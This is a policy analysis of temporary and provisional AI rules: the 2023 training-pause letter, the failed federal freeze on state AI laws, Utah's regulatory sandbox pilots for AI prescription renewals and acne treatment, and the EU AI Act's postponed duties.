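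An inspector could change this by fining violators. If the inspector catches a violator with probability p and fines it F, the expected fine is p × F. This must exceed 1 for a laboratory to pause when it expects its rival to pause, and 2 when it expects its rival to cheat. Under the letter, the only penalty for violators was embarrassment.

The institute's favourite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments, and attendees wrote rules for continuing the research safely. But that pause delayed researchers' experiments, whereas the one proposed in the 2023 letter would have delayed companies' next products.

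A pause might also have been useful without any new protocols. The institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Peter Stone, who wanted people to get some experience of how models "can be used and misused" before companies raced to build the next one. Millions of people would have kept using GPT-4 during the pause, and some of its harms would have become visible before a stronger model replaced it.

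Some critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. Others worried that the pause would let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, which is plausible, but it also thought six months too short for the safety work, which shows how little the pause asked for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with developers. This was a practical problem because a voluntary pause needs developers' cooperation.

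The pause proposed in the letter would also have let laboratories keep buying chips and improving their methods. A company could have spent the six months preparing a larger training run and started it the day after the pause ended. That would have made up some of the delay within months, unless the new protocols were ready by then.

### What the laboratories did

No laboratory is known to have paused because of the letter. According to Gizmodo, Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". He was correcting an early draft of the letter and did not promise to wait. On 10 May Google (2023) announced that its next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training". Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 2.4 times as many as GPT-4. Both estimates are rough, but Google was probably doing what the signatories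 had asked laboratories not to do. At the end of May the Future of Life Institute (2023) itself saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, later said he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. The letter did better at this than at bringing about a pause, as Senate hearings, voluntary safety commitments at the White House and a British summit on AI safety all followed within eight months. But GPT-4 and ChatGPT would have drawn politicians' attention to the subject anyway, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

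When the six months ended in September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended licences that would depend on developers proving to a regulator that their systems were safe. The institute did not ask for a second six-month pause. Tegmark compared licensing to drug approval, in which a company that needs longer to show that a product is safe has to wait longer. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments could slow AI releases if they wanted to.

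### The freeze in the House and the Senate

The freeze on state laws was a clause in a section on modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to Sullivan (2025) in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. The clause, reproduced in the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, barred states and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing laws that limited or restricted AI. It also covered "automated decision systems", such as software that scores loan applications. Tuquero (2025) noted an exemption for laws that make AI easier to use.

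States could still have passed AI laws. According to a briefing on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority but excludes matters unrelated to the budget. The Senate version therefore made the freeze a condition of federal broadband money. Reason reported that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this after the committee specified that the condition did not apply to the whole $42 billion programme. It was supposed to apply only to $500 million of new money. Tech Policy Press doubted that the text was that limited, and warned that states might have to choose between rural internet access and the power to prevent AI harms.

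Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and recording artists. She and Ted Cruz, the freeze's main sponsor in the Senate, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt certain laws. The deal collapsed during the final session of votes, as Inside Privacy recounts, and Blackburn joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the freeze. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress, which had opposed the freeze. The bill became law without the freeze three days later.

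The margin of the vote overstates senators' opposition to the freeze. Even Cruz voted to remove it, because by then it had no chance of surviving. Several of the ideas behind the freeze soon returned.

### Conflicting laws or unregulated harms

Senator Bernie Moreno summarized the supporters' case to Fortune (2025): "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Axios (2025) reported that 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures in 2025 by late June. A company can comply with most such laws at once, even where they differ. It could not do so if one state required a chatbot's maker to keep conversations for two years and another required deletion after thirty days. If states required different levels of testing, the company could meet the strictest standard everywhere. But then the strictest state would set the rule for the whole country, and voters in the other 49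 would have had no say.

This argument is strongest for rules about developing models, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It is much weaker for rules about how a local employer or landlord uses AI, since employers and landlords already follow laws that vary by state on almost everything else.

Opponents objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Cochrane made this point from the right in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*. Legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the freeze. A second briefing on the Senate Commerce Committee's website predicted a "ten-year vacuum" in privacy protection and argued that lenders could use algorithms to escape state limits on predatory loans. Cruz maintained that general laws, such as consumer protection laws,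 would still apply. Judges would have had to decide whether applying an ordinary lending law to an algorithm counted as regulating AI, and consumers might have waited years for a ruling.

The freeze would also have stopped states from learning from one another. If Ohio requires audits of AI hiring tools and Indiana does not, researchers can compare the results, much as economists compared Italy with its neighbours when ChatGPT was unavailable there. With almost no state acting for a decade, Congress would have learned little about which rules work. Hung (2026) objects on more political grounds that a federal law of this kind threatens to leave no room for any local voice.

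### Federal efforts since July 2025

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again trying to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to do that.

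The proposals in Congress changed during 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that combined a three-year limit on state laws about AI development with federal rules. In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office presents as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors had narrowed the limit on state laws after seven weeks of comments. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to the limit and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes another draft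 that Senate negotiators were discussing in September.

| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Federal rules in exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten years, most laws regulating AI | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Five years, with exemptions | None | Collapsed before a vote |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three years, laws on AI development | A national framework | Sponsors revised it |
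| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower than in the June draft | Published safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports for the largest developers | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation |

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department has backed xAI, the maker of Grok, in its challenge to a Minnesota law. The law bans AI tools that undress people in pictures, the abuse for which Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds in July 2026. On 4 September the court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, mainly because xAI had waited almost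 three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. States can therefore still enforce AI laws, but they may have to defend them against the federal government as well as the industry.

### Moratoria that end on a date

The House freeze would have lasted ten years from enactment, and it did not require Congress or any federal agency to do anything in that time. Its exceptions depended only on the type of state law. If the bill had become law with the clause in it, the freeze would have ended in July 2035 whether or not Congress had passed a federal AI law. A ten-year freeze beginning in 2015 would have started before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and ended after ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

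A long freeze with no federal replacement also makes a replacement less likely. Companies want a single federal law largely because state laws are a nuisance to them, so freezing those laws removes much of their reason to bargain. The freeze could also have ended awkwardly, because the clause blocked enforcement but left the statutes in place. Old state laws could all have become enforceable again on one day in 2035, with rules for products that nobody sold any more.

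Making the freeze last until Congress passed a federal law would have fixed one problem, but anyone who preferred no regulation could then have prolonged the freeze by blocking the bill. A better design would end the freeze when a federal law on the same harms takes effect, or after two years if there is none. Companies would then need Congress to act before the deadline, and states would know how long they had to wait.

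The training pause had the opposite fault, because it set out a long list of work and allowed very little time for it. A short period was still sensible for a voluntary request, since it limited what each laboratory stood to lose. But the pause also needed a named body to report after six months on which protocols existed and whether laboratories were following them, and a rule for what would happen next. New York's law combined an earliest date with a study and an official's decision, which shows that such an arrangement is possible.

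### A prohibition that ends on conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed conditions instead of a time limit. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety.

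One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement was not a call for a temporary pause like the one in 2023. The prohibition would still be a provisional rule, because the statement sets conditions for lifting it. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the words "not lifted before" mean that a government could keep the prohibition after both were met. The statement also sets no time for deciding, so the prohibition continues if nobody acts.

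"Broad scientific consensus" could mean several things. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 100 put it at 20%. Nine in ten would consider superintelligence fairly safe, yet the average estimate would be about 2.1%, a risk no regulator would accept for an aircraft. A usable test would have to specify who counts as a scientist, what share must agree, and the highest risk they may accept. It should also apply to a specific design, since one safe way of building superintelligence would not make every other way safe.

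Scientists would also have to agree about the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker models, prove theorems about how a design behaves, or test methods of control on systems only slightly more capable than people. All of these approaches involve extrapolation, which some researchers would never accept. Critics can fairly object that requiring agreement could make the prohibition permanent. Supporters can answer that if researchers cannot find persuasive evidence of safety, they have good reason not to proceed.

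Public buy-in is easier to measure but no easier to define. A commenter on the forum post by plex (2025), also titled *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI before someone had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll shows that the condition was not met in 2025, but it leaves open how people would answer after scientists had declared a design safe, and what should happen if Americans agreed and Indians did not. A legislative vote or a referendum would carry more authority, because voters would know that their answer had consequences.

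The statement names no judge for either condition. Company scientists know most about the newest models but have a financial interest in the answer, and researchers who signed the statement have already taken a public position. An international panel of both groups could report each year on whether a specific design met a published standard, with dissenting members explaining their reasons. National legislatures could then vote on buy-in, and the prohibition would stay in place wherever they voted no. Since one country going ahead could expose all the others to the risk, governments would also have to agree on whose refusal was enough to stop a project. Even with a clear exit condition, they would need inspectors and penalties.

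## Utah's time-limited AI pilots

Utah's AI law lets officials agree to relax a rule for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at a time, and use the results to decide whether the rule needs changing. The law is much narrower than the training pause, which would have bound every leading laboratory, or the freeze on state AI laws, which would have bound all fifty states. Under Utah's agreements, an AI system has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026, and in October the state approved another that can start patients on acne treatment.

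### How Utah relaxes a rule

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce, along with a regulatory sandbox that the office runs. A company whose AI product conflicts with a Utah rule can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state sets the rule aside or applies it more leniently. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors and pharmacists. Each agreement covers only the company that applied for it, and changing the rule for everyone is up to the legislature, or to the agency through its ordinary rule-making.

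An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it can monitor the risks. Each agreement must state the rule being relaxed, the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. The office must audit the company regularly and can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason. All other laws still apply. Before 30 November each year, the office reports its findings to a committee of legislators and recommends legislation. This reporting partly addresses Ruschemeier's concern that sandbox supervisors learn how a technology behaves but cannot change the law.

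A first agreement can last at most 12 months. A company that wants an extension must ask at least 30 days before the agreement ends, and the office must answer before it expires. If the company does not ask or the office refuses, the exception ends and the old rule applies again. Stack Overflow's ban, by contrast, continued because no one acted to end it.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, raised the number of possible extensions from one to two, so a pilot can now run for three years. That gives slow harms more time to appear, but it lets a company operate under an exception for longer before anyone decides about the rule. The amendment added the duty to audit and let courts, public schools and local governments, as well as state agencies, make agreements. It also created "joint interpretation agreements", which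 clarify how a rule applies to an AI product.

The amendment removed a sentence from the 2024 Act that had required the office to work with participants to "establish benchmarks and assess outcomes". The office can still set benchmarks and must still report outcomes to legislators, but the Act no longer requires a benchmark for any particular pilot.

### The Act's own expiry date

The Act has a sunset clause, separate from the time limits on the pilots. Legislators originally set its repeal for 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the date to 1 July 2027. (The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* gives the old date as 7 May, but the bill itself strikes out 1 May.)

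The 2025 bill changed the date without requiring an evaluation of the sandbox. There would have been little to evaluate, since the state's first agreement was about three months old when the governor signed the bill in March. One year was too short for a new office to hire staff, negotiate an agreement, run a pilot and report on it. The 2026 amendment kept the new date.

### The first agreement and the chatbot law

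That first agreement, signed on 2 December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing an app for schools to offer to teenagers. The state's announcement, reproduced by TechBuzz News (2024), describes the app as a way to talk about relationships, emotions and personal goals. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in Utah, and a chatbot that discusses a teenager's emotions can easily end up providing it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* explains that the company would have 30 days to correct the problem if this happened. The company also needed a procedure for referring severe cases to a trusted adult.

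In March 2025 Utah adopted HB 452, a law on mental health chatbots. It bars companies from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information and from placing undisclosed advertising in conversations. Companies gain a legal defence if they keep proper records and have a policy on matters such as safety testing and the involvement of licensed professionals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ElizaChat agreement and the office's discussions with interested parties helped shape the law.

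Given the dates, the pilot is unlikely to have supplied evidence from use. A list of press releases from the Utah Department of Commerce, apparently in reverse chronological order, shows the office's recommendations to legislators on AI in mental health before the ElizaChat announcement. The law followed less than four months after the agreement. The announcement had described the app as still in development, and it is unclear whether any student had used it by the time of the law.

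Negotiating the agreement could still have taught officials which safeguards a company would accept and where the therapy rules were ambiguous. But they could have learned this from talks with any company, and the negotiations would not have shown them whether the app helped or harmed teenagers. HB 452 is therefore better evidence that the office's consultations are useful than that its sandbox is.

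### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It asked Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions, so that patients would not run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, and its 12-month term began then. The service launched in January 2026, so the first term included less than ten months of operation.

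The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber. Patients kept their right to sue. Utah could not waive federal law, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

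To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and both patients and pharmacists can ask for a human.

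The drug list has 192 entries in nine classes. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamin E and melatonin, but the list also includes riskier drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Doctronic left out controlled substances and injectable drugs.

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the AI's decisions | What the company measures |
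|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with doctors; successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

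Accounts differ on how much review phase two requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in that phase. The contract as signed requires a doctor to review every decision, and an April 2026 letter from state officials describes clinician review soon after each prescription, with random sampling only in phase three. The contract changes listed in the office's FAQ do not include a switch to sampling in phase two. The 10% figure therefore most likely belongs to phase three.

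The agreement names the benchmarks for each phase but not the scores needed to pass. Doctronic might have needed to agree with doctors in 80% of cases or in 99%. The pilot cannot enter phase two without the office's approval, but the office had not committed in advance to any standard for granting it.

Even a perfect record in phase one would leave a lot of doubt about rare errors. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 dangerous ones. The 1,000 patients in phase two would narrow the range considerably, but in that phase patients would get the medicine before a doctor had looked at the case.

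### From 250 in total to 250 in each group

The office has since changed the test for leaving phase one. According to its FAQ, the pilot previously advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The signed agreement counts patients, not prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* already describes a count of 250 in each drug class, which matches the newer rule and not the agreement.

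The change is a clear improvement. If 2% of renewals are for blood thinners, the AI could have begun renewing them on its own under the old rule after doctors had checked about five, whereas the new rule requires doctors to check 250 blood thinner renewals first.

Even with grouping, a riskier drug could enter phase two because of other drugs' results. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, the cardiovascular group contains about 40 entries, mostly common treatments for blood pressure and cholesterol. Flecainide, a riskier drug, was in that class until the office removed it.

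The new test may also take a long time to meet, since it covers nine groups of 250 prescriptions, or 2,250 in total. At a hypothetical 40 renewals a month, checking them all would take more than four and a half years, longer than any Utah pilot can run. Groups of commonly prescribed drugs would advance, while the rest would stay under full review. That is probably right for patients, but the state would get no evidence about how the AI handles less common drugs without a doctor's prior approval.

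### The first five months

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

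In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. The pilot was still in phase one, so there were probably a few hundred requests at most. The last column of the table applies the published percentages to a hypothetical 200 requests.

| Result | Published share | If there were 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 144 |
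| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 131 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommendations | 140 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 56 |
| Doctor agreed that the case needed one | 69% of those cases | 39 |
| Doctor thought the AI overly cautious | 31% of those cases | 17 |

With 144 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval around the 91% figure would run from about 85% to 95%. That sample is large enough to show that the AI's recommendations were not wildly off, but too small to show whether one renewal in a thousand would hurt somebody.

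Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post by an economist, correctly describes the 97% figure as the share of recommendations with which at least one of two doctors agreed. When the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. As far as the published accounts show, no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. Reviewing only the cases that the first doctor did not approve can only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also questioned 9% of the approved renewals, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases.

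The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in moving to the next phase, and the design gave outsiders no way to tell whether they were scrupulous. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, its recommendation and the doctor's approval could both have been wrong in the same way. The office had begun an independent review by the time Fierce Healthcare wrote about the results. Reviewers would catch such omissions by interviewing a sample of patients afresh, but not by only rereading the files.

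The state wants to know whether patients stay healthy, and agreement between a doctor and an AI is only an indirect measure of that. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine, wrote to the state medical board that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. Everyone may think a routine renewal is correct and still miss that chance. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine is also at risk. To weigh these risks, the state would have to follow patients in the months after a renewal and compare them with similar patients who used ordinary channels.

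Doctronic and the state reacted differently to the 31% of referrals that doctors considered overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The office wrote in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that overcaution was welcome in a new system and that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. The office has the better argument, because a system tuned to refer fewer healthy patients will probably also refer fewer sick ones, and the results from before the change would no longer describe it. TechTarget also reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford University that vendors may significantly alter a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

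### The medical board's letter

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office asking it to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

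The lack of consultation is odd, because Doctronic had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn from experience, and the agreement provides for sharing benchmark results with the board. State law only required the office to consult the relevant agency, which was the Division of Professional Licensing. The board advises that division.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the division and the AI office said they refused mainly because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reported monthly, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot. They denied any financial motive. They also said the board should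 have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

The board ratified the letter unanimously on 21 May. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), two of the members who voted had not signed it in April. The board also voted to meet with the AI office about how to regulate such pilots. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, had meanwhile backed the call for a suspension.

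The state had the stronger argument on phase one. A patient whose renewal a doctor has approved is in roughly the same position as any other telehealth patient, and a suspension would have stopped data collection without making anyone much safer. That argument does not apply to phase two, in which a doctor may discover a mistake only after the patient has started taking the pills. The board's complaint about timing was also fair. Its members could have raised their objections to particular drugs before the launch, when Doctronic could easily have changed the list.

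The two sides later set up a working group that meets regularly and comments on new proposals. The group gives the board earlier input but no power to veto proposals.

### What the office changed, and on what grounds

The criticism led to proposed changes within weeks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of 30 days and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. It also proposed limits on steroids and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

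Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

The FAQ confirms that the office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. It also says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. It is unclear whether the tighter rules for blood thinners and steroids took effect.

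Most of the memorandum concerns whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record. A Surescripts entry shows that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not later changes in the patient's health, such as failing kidneys. The office considered three options: require the record or a free video visit with a doctor, recommend them and note the reasons of patients who decline, or change nothing. It chose the second. It cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A strict requirement might have excluded the people the pilot was meant to help. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without consulting a full record.

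Part of the office's reasoning is weak. It relied on doctors' reviews in phase one to show that the AI could manage without records, although in the later phases those reviews come too late to stop a renewal. It also said that the drug list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memorandum uses as an example of when recent kidney tests matter. The memorandum also proposes laboratory tests for chlorthalidone and all three listed drugs that prevent blood clots.

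These revisions made the pilot safer, but they had little to do with the pilot's own data. The memorandum attributes the concerns about particular drugs to public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards, who knew the risks of flecainide long before Doctronic existed. Publicity prompted them to comment, and consulting them before the launch could have raised the same concerns. The pilot's data may still lead to other changes, especially if results differ between medication groups.

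### Nolla and the outside evaluators

On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists their subjects as acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The office says outside evaluators will also vet new proposals, and independent auditors and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and try to defeat the safeguards. Outside review could correct the main weakness of the Doctronic results, provided the evaluators can publish findings the office or the company dislikes.

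Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI diagnoses a condition and starts treatment. The office limited the possible harm by allowing only mild treatments that patients put on their skin, such as azelaic acid. The AI must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin.

The FAQ describes three stages of oversight.

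1. Two independent Utah-licensed doctors approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Once the AI and the doctors have agreed in at least 95% of cases, and the AI has missed no "hard stop" across hundreds of cases, the company can apply to have doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the event. A hard stop is a fact, such as pregnancy, that must prevent a prescription.
3. Later, auditors check at least 10% of cases each month, and doctors review every reported injury or disagreement at once.

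If there is a severe injury, data breach or critical failure, the pilot returns to full review by doctors, and the company must report the incident within 24 hours.

Unlike the Doctronic agreement, this plan has pass marks, and the office published them before it had any results. One of them is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose the AI sees 300 patients, of whom 20 have a reason to be turned away. Even if it catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because only those 20 patients tested the safeguard. Auditors could cheaply test it more thoroughly by having actors or simulated patients mention a pregnancy in passing, several hundred times and in different words. It is also unclear whether the two doctors must be independent of Nolla or only of each other.

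### The end of Doctronic's first term

Doctronic's first 12 months ended around 24 October 2026, and the office does not appear to have announced whether it extended the agreement. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, two weeks before the term ended. According to the FAQ, any continuation is the office's decision.

By law, Doctronic had to request any extension by late September, and the office had to answer before the term ran out. So either the office granted an extension with little publicity, or the AI's permission to renew prescriptions ended. If it ended, Doctronic had to give the office a final report by late November on any injuries, complaints and lawsuits.

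Neither the Act nor the agreement specifies what the office must find before it grants an extension. A well-founded decision would rest on the number of renewals in each medication group, the independent review, and some evidence that patients had benefited. The office could also reasonably grant a first extension because the pilot had run too few months to produce much evidence, but that would be a poor reason to grant a second.

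An extension to October 2027 would run past 1 July 2027, when the Act that permits it expires unless legislators intervene. The office's power to make these agreements would end the same day, and the Act has no provision for pilots still running then. The last report the Act requires the office to give legislators before that date was due before 30 November 2026.

When legislators meet early in 2027, they could change the Act's expiry date again, as they did in 2025, and the pilots could continue as exceptions. They could let the Act lapse, which would end even a successful pilot. Or they could use the results to rewrite the rule on who may authorise a refill, for instance by letting any qualified AI renew blood pressure drugs but not blood thinners. The results published so far are too limited to support such a rule until someone other than Doctronic has checked far more cases.

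## Postponed AI laws in the European Union and Colorado

Utah relaxes existing rules for one company at a time, while the European Union and Colorado postponed the main duties in broad AI laws. Both passed their laws in 2024 and initially gave companies roughly two years to prepare for those duties. The EU's postponement took effect six days before most of its duties for high-risk AI were due to begin. Colorado postponed its law once and then replaced it before it applied.

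### How the EU planned to revise its AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were scheduled to take effect in stages over the following three years. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment (for example, software that sorts job applications), education and law enforcement. A second group of high-risk systems, in Annex I, is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

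The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, several tools for keeping these rules up to date.

| Tool | What the Commission does | Evidence it considers | Speed | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Adds, modifies or removes uses on the Annex III list | Risk compared with uses already listed | No deadline to act; three to six months for objections | None |
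| Article 51 | Changes the computing threshold for the most capable models | Technical progress, such as better algorithms or chips | No deadline to act; three to six months for objections | None announced |
| Article 112, annual review | Reports on whether the high-risk list and the bans need changing | Views of governments and the public, and records of incidents | Once a year | One report, in May 2026 |
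| Article 112, wider reviews | Reports on the eight areas, on enforcement and on the whole Act | Staffing, fines, standards and new companies, among other things | August 2028, 2029 and 2031 | None due yet |

Articles 7 and 51 let the Commission make amendments through delegated acts, without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. By comparison, the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties, took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

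artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets fairly strict conditions. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including the harm a use has already caused, whether people can avoid the system and how easily someone can reverse its decisions. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removal would not weaken protection overall. A therapy chatbot may fit none of the eight areas, and adding a ninth would require ordinary legislation.

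The Omnibus also delayed this tool, perhaps unintentionally. Article 7 is in the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems, and the new start date applies to that whole part. On a plain reading, the Commission cannot use Article 7 until December 2027.

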